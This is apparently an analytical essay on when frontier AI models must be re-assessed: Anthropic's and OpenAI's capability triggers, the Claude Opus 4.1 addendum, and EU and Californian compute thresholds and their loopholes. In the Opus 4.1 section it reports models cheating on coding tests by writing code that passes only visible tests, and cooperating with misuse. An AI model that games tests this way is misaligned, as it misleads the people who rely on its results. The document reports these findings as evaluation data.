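From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's trigger for AI models worked much like the FDA's rule for modified devices. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had assessed in full, however many releases had come in between. A new full assessment was due if the model was "notably more capable", which Anthropic defined as meeting at least one of two criteria:

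- a compute criterion, under which the model's results on automated tests in risk-relevant areas had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them;
- a calendar criterion, under which six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated.

If a model met neither criterion, Anthropic did not have to test it further. If it met either, staff had to map the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They had to try to draw out those skills as a realistic attacker would, using versions of the model without safety training. They also had to forecast, informally, whether more training or better techniques would raise the results before the next round of tests. Ideally, this took about a month.

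The company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had reached the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. When a model falls outside the trigger, the developer does not have to show this.

A full assessment has to remain a fair guide until the next one, so a company that allows a fourfold increase between assessments needs to be confident that its models will stay safe over that whole range. A model just below a danger threshold can improve much less before crossing it than a model far below it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could, but did not have to, limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. The standard margin was the same however close a model was to the threshold.

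### Measuring effective compute

Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so a developer has to infer it from test scores, using earlier models to estimate how quickly scores rise as compute grows.

Suppose scores on a biology test have risen by six points with every doubling of compute, and a new model scores nine points more than the last fully assessed one. Nine points correspond to 1.5 doublings, so the model has about 2.8 times the effective compute and needs no full assessment. But if the true rate is four points per doubling, the same nine points correspond to 2.25 doublings, or about 4.8 times, and a full assessment is due. The outcome depends on the estimated trend, and two competent teams could easily estimate it differently. The problem is worse on tests that models have nearly mastered, because scores there hardly rise even when the underlying ability does.

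Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, but it called the measurement "an open research question" and said it might replace the concept with something similar.

It also could not convert improvements made after pre-training, such as better prompting and agent tools, into the same unit, so the policy had a calendar criterion. Six months is easy to check, but it can cover a lot of progress or very little. The policy also did not combine the two kinds of improvement. A model with 3.5 times the effective compute and five months of accumulated fine-tuning met neither criterion, though it might have improved more than a model that met one of them.

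If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, Anthropic's example of a normal pace, it takes 7.6 months to grow fourfold (12 × ln 4 / ln 9), so the six-month calendar criterion applied first. The compute criterion would have applied first only if growth exceeded sixteenfold a year, or fourfold every six months. At the 81-fold growth that Anthropic counts as double the normal pace, a fourfold increase takes 3.8 months. At an ordinary pace, the fourfold threshold was therefore mostly a precaution against sudden acceleration. In the six-release series described earlier, with a release every three and a half months, a developer following both criteria would have had to do a full assessment at the second release instead of the third.

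Under an anchored comparison, measurement errors matter less if the developer tests the new model directly against the last assessed one than if it estimates the size of each step and multiplies the estimates. If it underestimates each of three 1.9-fold steps as 1.55-fold, the total appears to be 3.7-fold, which is below the margin, although the real figure is 6.9-fold. The same proportional error in a single direct comparison would give 5.6-fold, and the developer would still have to do the assessment.

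### How the numbers changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. In 2024 the company kept the fourfold step but lengthened the interval, partly because one round of evaluations had run late. Anthropic later added in its change log that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

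It also dropped the rule of spending 1% of a model's compute on drawing out the model's abilities, and replaced the sixfold safety buffer with a general duty to estimate how further progress would change the results.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used a smaller step. OpenAI (2023) promised to run its evaluations as often as needed to notice any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after training, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The tests covered versions of the model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, without safeguards.

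OpenAI did not specify whether the doubling was measured from the previous release or from the last model tested. If each release has 1.9 times the effective compute of the one before, no release doubles its predecessor's, but every second release has more than double that of the last model tested. OpenAI's general promise to notice any non-trivial change would have applied under either reading, so the ambiguity mattered less than it would in a rule based only on the number. The tests also took place during training, so OpenAI could not have avoided them by releasing models more often.

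| Rule | When new tests were due | Longest gap if effective compute grows ninefold a year | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | At 4x effective compute and every three months | 3 months | Replaced in October 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | At more than 2x effective compute, after a major breakthrough, or as needed | 3.8 months | Replaced in April 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | At 4x effective compute or after six months | 6 months | Replaced in February 2026 |

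The testing rules in OpenAI's 2025 framework contain no such step, only the general rule about models with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold. OpenAI cited its progress with reasoning models as one reason for the revision. A rule tied to compute becomes harder to apply when a model can improve a lot without a larger training run.

All three rules are therefore gone. No version of any of them lasted much more than sixteen months, although Anthropic's fourfold step survived one rewrite and stayed in force from September 2023 to February 2026. The two companies that tried a numerical step found that effective compute was hard to measure or was an increasingly poor match for how they improved their models.

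### What Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a full assessment in May 2025, and an updated version, Claude Opus 4.1, that August. In its *System Card Addendum* (2025), Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 met neither criterion relative to Opus 4, so no new assessment was required. Anthropic could have released the model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, but it ran its automated tests anyway.

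Anthropic had already placed both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard as a precaution. The standard is a set of protections against misuse and theft of the weights. The tests were mainly meant to confirm that Opus 4.1 was still well below the next level, at which a model could, for example, substantially help a state's biological weapons programme or do all the work of a junior AI researcher.

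The results moved in both directions:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on novel biological engineering | 0.47 | 0.48 | Not given |
| One of two long virology tasks | 0.72 | 0.67 | Not given |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 21 |
| Training a model by reinforcement learning on text | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
| Making the training of a language model faster | 2.99x | 2.84x | 4x |
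| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 | None |

Most of the biological results were within a few points of the old ones, and Anthropic found no significant difference on any of the tests for the next safety level. This is good evidence that the old assessment still described the new model fairly well, at least for the abilities tested.

The software result is less reassuring. Opus 4 was 4.4 problems short of the threshold and Opus 4.1 was 2.6 short, so a modest update covered about two-fifths of the remaining distance. Two more updates of the same size would have raised the score to 22, past the threshold, though neither would have looked like a major advance. This is not a forecast, because scores on a single test fluctuate and several of the AI research scores fell. But it shows that a small update can use up a noticeable part of the margin, and outsiders can see this only because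 Anthropic published results it was not obliged to share.

The company left out all tests that needed human participants, including attempts by experts to misuse the model and trials of how much it helps people with dangerous tasks. It did not arrange new tests by outside government partners before release. It also skipped its second set of AI research tests, a survey of how its own staff used the model, and any test on which earlier models had already reached the top. For a model this close to its predecessor, that seems a sensible way to save experts' time. However, the tests it did run would have missed any new skill in Opus 4.1 that only an expert would notice.

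The addendum gives no figure for Opus 4.1's effective compute. Anthropic supported its conclusion with a set of similar scores, so readers can judge whether the two models look alike but cannot check how far Opus 4.1 was from the fourfold margin.

Some of the other findings are unrelated to effective compute. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. On coding tasks that can elicit cheating, such as writing code that passes only the visible tests, Opus 4.1 cheated 12% of the time, compared with 9% for Opus 4. A rule based only on capability wouldn't require a developer to look for changes like these.

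Anthropic also corrected mistakes in its earlier report. It had written that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible coding tasks when told not to, but the right figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 scored 18%. Anyone comparing that with the published 5% would have concluded that the new model cheated far more often, when the rate had hardly changed. The earlier report also gave two wrong scores for a test of whether a model can help people evade the screening of DNA orders. An anchored comparison is only as accurate as the report on the older model, and repeating the old tests is one way to check that report.

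### Replacing the number with a judgment

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in force from July sets no numerical threshold for when a new model needs its own analysis. In addition to its regular Risk Reports, the company promises to publish an analysis of any model it publicly deploys that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all models whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

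The older rule determined whether Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment, the result of which could stop a release. GovAI notes that the company's earlier policies committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Under the new rule, the trigger determines whether Anthropic must publish an extra document. Much of the company's testing may continue either way, and a model that narrowly misses the trigger now avoids less than it would have under the older rule.

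The comparison point has also changed, and this may matter more than the missing number. Under the old rule it was the last fully assessed model, which was still Opus 4 after the release of Opus 4.1. It is now any model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, and Anthropic counts a system card as such an analysis. The short addendum on Opus 4.1 discussed biological weapons and automated AI research, so Opus 4.1 would probably have become the comparison point under the new rule, although no expert had spent time trying to misuse it.

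If a developer published a similar addendum with every small update, the comparison point would move with each release and no longer be anchored. This would be milder than the pure loophole because the public would have test results for every model and could compare them to see the total change. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports would also still cover every public model. But the individual analysis, which is meant for a model well beyond any analysed before, might never be required.

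The word "or" creates a narrower problem. A previous model qualifies for comparison if Anthropic has analysed its risks in biological and chemical weapons, serious misalignment "or" automated AI research. Read literally, a model whose report covered only automated research could be the comparison point for a new model with much better biological skills. Anthropic probably intends to compare models on the same risks, and could easily say so.

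One advantage of the number over a judgment was that the developer could apply it during training, long before a release. If the effective compute of a model still in pre-training equalled that of a model that needed stricter security, Anthropic had to pause training until that security was in place. Under the new rule, the analysis of a public model is due when the company deploys it. Separate promises cover risky models that only the staff use.

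The Responsible Scaling Officer also used to have less discretion, with the power to order a full assessment of a model below the margin but not to excuse a model that had reached it. The current wording, "significantly more capable", allows a decision either way. The current policy also provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. A reviewer could check a calculation of 4.3 against a margin of four, but would find it much harder to call a considered opinion about significance a breach of procedure.

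Even so, the old rule was less firm than it might seem. Anthropic never published the calculation for Opus 4.1, and the policy had no settled method for doing one. Anthropic could also change the number, as it changed the three-month interval after missing it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the rewrite, makes a similar point about the policy as a whole. It predicts that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some people, but notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise them.

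A judgment can also include factors that a compute figure leaves out. The individual analyses are supposed to consider a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, as well as its capabilities. An increase in cheating like the one in Opus 4.1 could count, though it did not count in the fourfold test. Gains from post-training could also count, without anyone having to convert them into compute or wait six months.

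The company has mostly lost a constraint on its own staff. Colleagues could once tell someone who wanted to release a model quickly that it was over the threshold. Now a colleague who disagrees has to win an argument about what "significantly" means.

### Exemptions for similar and derived models

Some policies instead use the last assessment to exempt a model that resembles one the developer has already found safe. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains such an exemption for models covered by the EU's AI Act.

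Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model is "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can adopt to meet their duties under the AI Act. Separate exemptions cover models that have not materially changed or are about to have a more capable successor. OpenAI still promises an update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, for example because further post-training has changed what the model can do.

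The phrase "similarly safe or safer" is in one respect more useful than a comparison of capability, because it refers to risk. A model can be more dangerous than its predecessor without being more capable, if it refuses fewer harmful requests or if the developer publishes its weights.

An exemption for similar models needs a firm rule about which models can serve as the safe reference. Suppose the reference model scores 50 on a test of dangerous skills, and the developer treats anything within two points as similar. A new model that scores 52 is then exempt. If that model can become the reference, a model that scores 54 is exempt as well, and after five releases the developer has reached 60 without a new assessment. If the reference has to be a model that went through the full process, the model that scores 54 is too far from it to be exempt. The word "similarly" then causes no trouble, however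 many models the developer exempts, because each has to be similar to the same assessed model.

A footnote in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework exempts models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent below the High level, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

OpenAI's wording makes the exemption conditional on a prior determination about the parent model, which appears to tie the exemption to an assessed model. If staff fine-tune an assessed model and then fine-tune the result, the second version's parent was never itself assessed, so on a strict reading the footnote does not cover it. On a looser reading, each version would inherit its parent's status, and one determination could cover a long line of fine-tuned models. OpenAI could rule this out by requiring a comparison with the most recent ancestor it had actually tested.

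The three techniques also carry different risks. Quantization should rarely make a model more capable, and a distilled model usually remains less capable than the one it learned from. Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, and OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss showed that specialised training and a web browser could improve its abilities in biology. The exception for a significant increase should cover such gains, but a developer needs some test results before it has a "reason to believe" that there has been one.

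The exemption has become less important for OpenAI's strongest models. Since GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology, a version derived from a leading model has usually had a parent above that level, so the footnote doesn't exempt it in biology.

### Who chooses the tests and judges the result

With a fixed comparison point, a developer still has to choose which tests to use. A weighted mix like the one Anthropic planned can hide a large gain in one dangerous field behind small gains elsewhere. For example, if a new model improves by the equivalent of three doublings of compute in biology and one doubling each in coding and other sciences, the equally weighted average is 1.67 doublings, or about 3.2 times the effective compute. The model stays below a fourfold margin even though its improvement in biology alone is eightfold.

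A developer can avoid this by applying the margin to each field separately. It would then have to do more full assessments, some because of a lucky result on one noisy test, but it could limit the extra work to the field concerned. Anthropic's definition referred to "risk-relevant domains" but left unclear whether a fourfold gain in only one of them was enough.

The tests also need replacing as models master them. Anthropic had good reason to skip tests on which Opus 4 had already reached the top score, since they could not have shown any improvement. But each dropped test leaves the new model and the reference model with fewer measurements in common. The developer can fix this by running the replacement test on the older model too, as long as it still has the weights. Otherwise, after a few rounds of replacement, nobody can tell how much better the newest model is than the last fully assessed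 one.

The company that wants to release the model makes all these decisions. Anthropic chose the tests for Opus 4.1, ran them, interpreted them and concluded that it owed no further work. The results it published support that conclusion. A less scrupulous company could have followed the same rule, chosen tests on which its model had barely improved, and published only the conclusion. To check such a conclusion, an outsider needs the name of the reference model, the scores of both models on the same tests and the reason for leaving any test out. The 2025 policy required none of this for a model below the margin.

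## Fixed compute thresholds

In an anchored comparison, the developer chooses the tests and interprets the results. Legislators in Europe and California wanted a trigger that doesn't depend on test results, so their laws impose duties when the number of operations used to train a model exceeds a fixed total.

A fixed compute threshold stops small updates from adding up unnoticed, as long as it counts cumulative training compute. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 1.2 × 10^24 for further training before each new release. The first update brings the total to 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the second to 9.4 × 10^24, and the third to 1.06 × 10^25, which is past the threshold. Every later version stays past it because further training can only add to the total. Dividing the same training among more releases doesn't help the developer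 avoid the threshold, and neither a rival's progress nor a stronger unreleased model changes the result.

If the law counted only the compute spent since the previous release, each update would count as 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer could keep updating the model indefinitely without reaching the threshold.

### The European and Californian thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, that total includes the compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning before deployment. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million.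 Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, shows the whole Act applying in 2028.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The act's heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill with the same threshold in 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes his veto message, in which he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on its actual risks.

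Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A new model trained with that much compute would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one, regardless of what its developer called it.

People who want an international treaty on AI agree even less on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify compute thresholds. One would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. Choosing the number is therefore a judgment about risk, and experts' choices differ by a factor of a thousand. The advantage of a fixed threshold is that legislators make this judgment once and in public, so a company's safety panel doesn't have to make it again for every release.

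### More models above the threshold every year

A fixed threshold covers more and more models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They started from Epoch AI's database of notable models, using 296 entries from 2017 to 2023, and proceeded as follows:

1. They projected the compute available for all AI work, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year.
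2. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assumed that the largest run in a year would use between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes as developers had divided it in the past. In 2023, about 90% had gone to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
5. They drew models at random in each size range until the compute ran out, repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and counted the models above each threshold.

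The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Counts so far are consistent with the forecast of 32 to 64 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models and could not rule out another 22. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. It projected about 10 in its more cautious scenario and about 80 in its more aggressive one.

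The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both forecasts rely on the same database. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023 and found that the true counts all fell within their intervals, but they had built the model with data from those years.

Regulators may have to deal with fewer models than forecast, because some will be available only in other countries, such as China. The number could also be higher if regulators count each release, because Epoch AI counts training runs. For example, it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3.

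The growth matters because regulators have few experts. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The median forecast implies about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028, so by 2028 there could be more new models each year than people to evaluate them.

A fixed compute threshold also affects smaller developers. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported on draft federal legislation that would let the government block a model posing a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. The investor David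 Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Many more developers will eventually be able to afford training runs above a fixed compute threshold, though probably not most developers. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million, so a run of 10^25 would have cost about $10 million in 2024. Kumar and Manning use a forecast in which chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If costs fell at the same rate, the smaller run would cost about $1.3 million by 2028, which many start-ups could afford.

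### Capable models below the threshold

The opposite failure is more serious for safety, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same training compute.

The six releases described earlier each had 1.9 times the effective compute of the one before. If that improvement came entirely from better methods, and the developer trained every version from scratch with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, none of them would reach the European threshold. The sixth would still perform like a model trained by the original method with 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds. A fixed compute threshold would then fail in the same way as a moving comparison.

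Real models show a milder version of this. Many developers don't reveal their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores, and it tested the method on models whose compute it already knew. A mid-sized Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP scored like a typical model trained with 2 × 10^25, and Qwen-2.5 72B, trained with 7.9 × 10^24, scored like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Both models were below the European threshold but performed like models above it. Some of the gap is noise, since the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average and were too low for a few models.

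Developers have also outperformed their own earlier models using less compute. The start-up Inflection reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The model outperformed Inflection-2, which used 10^25 FLOP, on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI nevertheless listed the newer model at 10^25 FLOP, assuming that it used at least as much compute as the weaker one. That assumption is reasonable for a database, but it would hide improvements made with less compute, which a compute threshold also misses.

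Reasoning models make the problem worse. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to make good use of more computation while answering can take very little extra compute and still improve its performance significantly. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they would put the second model well below both thresholds. *Beyond Training* also finds that no existing compute threshold imposes duties based on the computation a model uses while answering.

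These savings have mattered less for the leading companies' flagship models, because those companies have adopted better methods while also using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. A fixed threshold is most likely to miss models from companies that trail the leaders and small models from the leaders.

Fixed thresholds also miss specialised models. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP in other fields, including biology, and found none that developers had disclosed. A model built only for biological research could be dangerous when trained with a small fraction of that compute, and a threshold designed for chatbots would not cover it.

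### What counts as training compute

Even with a fixed threshold, a developer has to decide which operations to count. Pistillo and Villalobos examine techniques that let a developer stay below a threshold without giving up much capability, and propose a way to address each one.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | New general abilities once it uses about 15% of the original training compute | Count it when it exceeds 15%, whether in one round or in total |
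| Learning from an existing model, as in distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover any model whose "teacher" is above the threshold, or divide the threshold by 10 |
| Adding untrained parts to a trained model and training those (model expansion) | 20–76% less training compute | Lower the threshold, in the EU to 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Using far more compute to answer | About 100 times less training compute, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Convert the extra compute into training compute and add it |

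#### Fine-tuning

The 15% figure comes from a published formula that relates training compute to a model's error in predicting text. Pistillo and Villalobos take a 2% reduction in error as the smallest that is unlikely to be due to chance. According to the formula, a developer needs 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute to achieve it. That is a 14.4% increase, which they round up to 15%.

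They designed this rule for a US executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward that total. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Counting all fine-tuning would have been simpler, but fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, and people do it constantly. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

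The words "in total" are essential to the proposal because, without them, a developer could fine-tune and release a model every few months, using 10% of its original compute each time, and no round would count.

A weakness of the rule is that it measures general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos show that fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute can improve a model's scores considerably in a narrow field such as mathematics. A developer or attacker who wants a model to be good at one dangerous task could therefore stay below 15%. The European and Californian thresholds count fine-tuning more fully, although Pistillo and Villalobos think it is unclear whether the EU intends to count every small amount.

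#### Models that learn from other models

Distillation is harder to account for because the compute-heavy training was done on a different model. A company could train a powerful model above the threshold, never sell it, and distil it into a smaller model that it does sell. Pistillo and Villalobos call the unsold model "incognito".

The EU may be able to deal with part of this. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act can apply to models that a company never releases to the public. If so, the company would still have duties for the hidden model, but the smaller one could remain below the threshold. Recital 111 counts synthetic data generation, so the compute that the hidden model used to write training examples would probably count towards the smaller model's total. However, the Act does not clearly include the much larger amount of compute used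 to train the hidden model.

Companies have avoided other European rules in a similar way. Yew and colleagues recount that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that were not technically "genetically modified". Distillation likewise gives a company another way to make nearly the same product.

Covering every model with a teacher above the threshold is the better of the two proposed fixes because it does not require an estimate of how much compute distillation saves. However, the developer would have to disclose which teacher models it used, and those may belong to a competitor.

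#### Compute used while answering

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then lets it use 1,000 times the normal compute per answer for a model of its size, the proposed conversion would treat the extra compute as a 100-fold increase in training compute. The model would then count as 10^26 FLOP, well above the European threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos concede that few developers would choose this route just to avoid regulation, since every answer would become much more expensive. That cost is a real obstacle for a product with millions of users, but a much smaller one for an attacker who needs a few excellent answers. If the model is open-weight, the attacker decides how much compute to use, so the developer could not know the total in advance.

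#### The price of the repairs

These repairs would make the threshold harder to evade but less simple. Developers would have to convert different kinds of compute into one another using rough estimates, rather than just add up operations. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

Lower thresholds would also cover many more models. At the end of 2023, Epoch AI's database contained four models above 10^25 FLOP and 19 above 10^24. A regulator that divided its threshold by ten to catch distilled models would worsen the problem of covering too many models, unless it applied the lower threshold only to distilled ones.

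Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK also rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Outsiders' estimates are too rough to settle a close case. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral's first Large model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on its training cost and the price of renting chips. If the true cost per operation was 10% higher than Epoch AI assumed, the model was at or below the threshold.

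### A threshold that follows the largest training run

Kumar and Manning also consider a "frontier-connected" threshold, which moves with the largest model. A regulator would note the largest training run so far, and for the next three months would cover every new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals ranging from 6 to 35. If the cutoff were about a third of the largest run, the rule would cover six to eight.

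A regulator with a few dozen staff would find this steadiness attractive, but it follows largely from the forecast's assumptions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the largest run uses 16% of all training compute, roughly the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning used. Models within a factor of ten of it receive 90% of the compute and are on average about 40% as large. The number of such models is then 0.9 / (0.16 × 0.4), or about 14. This result doesn't depend on the total amount of compute, so it stays the same however fast training runs grow. The number would rise if more companies began to train models near the maximum size.

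The problem is that this comparison changes over time. Training compute for the largest models grows by a factor of four to five each year, so the largest run becomes ten times larger in 17 to 20 months. The largest model in the world today would therefore drop out of the tenfold window after about a year and a half, although it could still do everything it could do before.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the bottom of the window would have passed that figure around August 2026. A company that trained an identical model after that would have had no duties under the frontier-connected threshold, but the same duties as xAI under either fixed threshold.

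A company can also stay outside the window permanently by always training its best model with a twelfth of the compute of the largest run. After three years of 4.6-fold annual growth, it would be using 97 times as much compute as at the start and would still be out of scope. Its models would be about 20 months behind the leaders in compute, but less far behind in ability because it could use newer methods.

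This is still much better than a definition that requires a new model to exceed the best one. The leader cannot avoid coverage by releasing models in small increments, because the largest model is always in the window, and a rival three months behind is covered too. A definition that covers only the few largest models, such as Epoch AI's use of "frontier models" for the five largest at the time of release, would leave out a sixth model of nearly the same size.

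Kumar and Manning say the choice between the two kinds of threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the frontier. For help with biological weapons, the absolute amount seems more important, because working instructions still work after a better model appears. Relative position could matter more in cybersecurity if defenders use the newest models to find and repair flaws before attackers with older models can exploit them.

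A regulator could keep basic duties above a fixed threshold and use the moving window to decide which models its own experts examine first. A model that left the window would then get less attention from the regulator, but its developer's duties would continue. Kumar and Manning similarly suggest reducing the burden for less risky models while expanding the regulator's capacity.

### Compute as a first filter

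Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. They argue that it works as an initial filter to identify the models that need closer examination, an argument Kumar and Manning take from the AI governance researchers Heim and Koessler. Compute is related to capability, easy to count, and known early. Companies allocate it before a large training run begins, so a developer can usually tell in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, whereas tests of a finished model can only be run after training.

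Using a compute threshold as a filter is a good way to decide which models to test before any test results exist. But whether the threshold is really a filter depends on what happens to the models it catches. If they only have to go through automated tests, catching 165 models is not much of a burden. In the EU, a model that passes the threshold is subject to the full set of duties unless its developer successfully disputes the presumption. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is among the experts who support revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

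Regulators who use a compute threshold as a filter also need another way to cover the dangerous models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can do this by designating models on its own initiative. California's definition rests on compute alone, so the law does not cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however strong the evidence of danger.

Defenders also answer that legislators can update the number, but this has been slow in the EU. By July 2025, France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission still had not committed to a change,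 although it expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

It is also unclear whether an update should raise or lower the threshold. The growing number of models is a reason to raise it, better methods are a reason to lower it, and no single number can solve both problems. If methods improved enough each year to double what an operation achieves, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

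The Act's wording leans towards raising the threshold. In the text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission's guidelines, in a copy published by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. If the Commission raised the number whenever models above it became common, the fixed threshold would become a relative one, updated every few years instead of with every release. The Commission could avoid this by raising the number only after assessments had shown that models of that size were not dangerous.

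An early draft of the bill that Newsom vetoed accounted for better algorithms in another way. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a version from May 2024 that also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Because the reference year was fixed, a developer that later reached the same performance with a tenth of the compute would still have been covered. The legislature dropped this wording before it passed the bill. The wording would have covered many of the models that better algorithms keep under a compute threshold, but counting operations would no longer have been enough to tell whether a model was covered, and developers would have had to predict its benchmark results.

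## Fixed capability thresholds

California legislators dropped wording that compared a model's performance with what developers could achieve in a fixed year. Companies' safety frameworks make a similar comparison for dangerous abilities. They define a threshold as something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and compare that help with what people could do in a particular past year.

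### Baselines with a date

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. It reaches the High level in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

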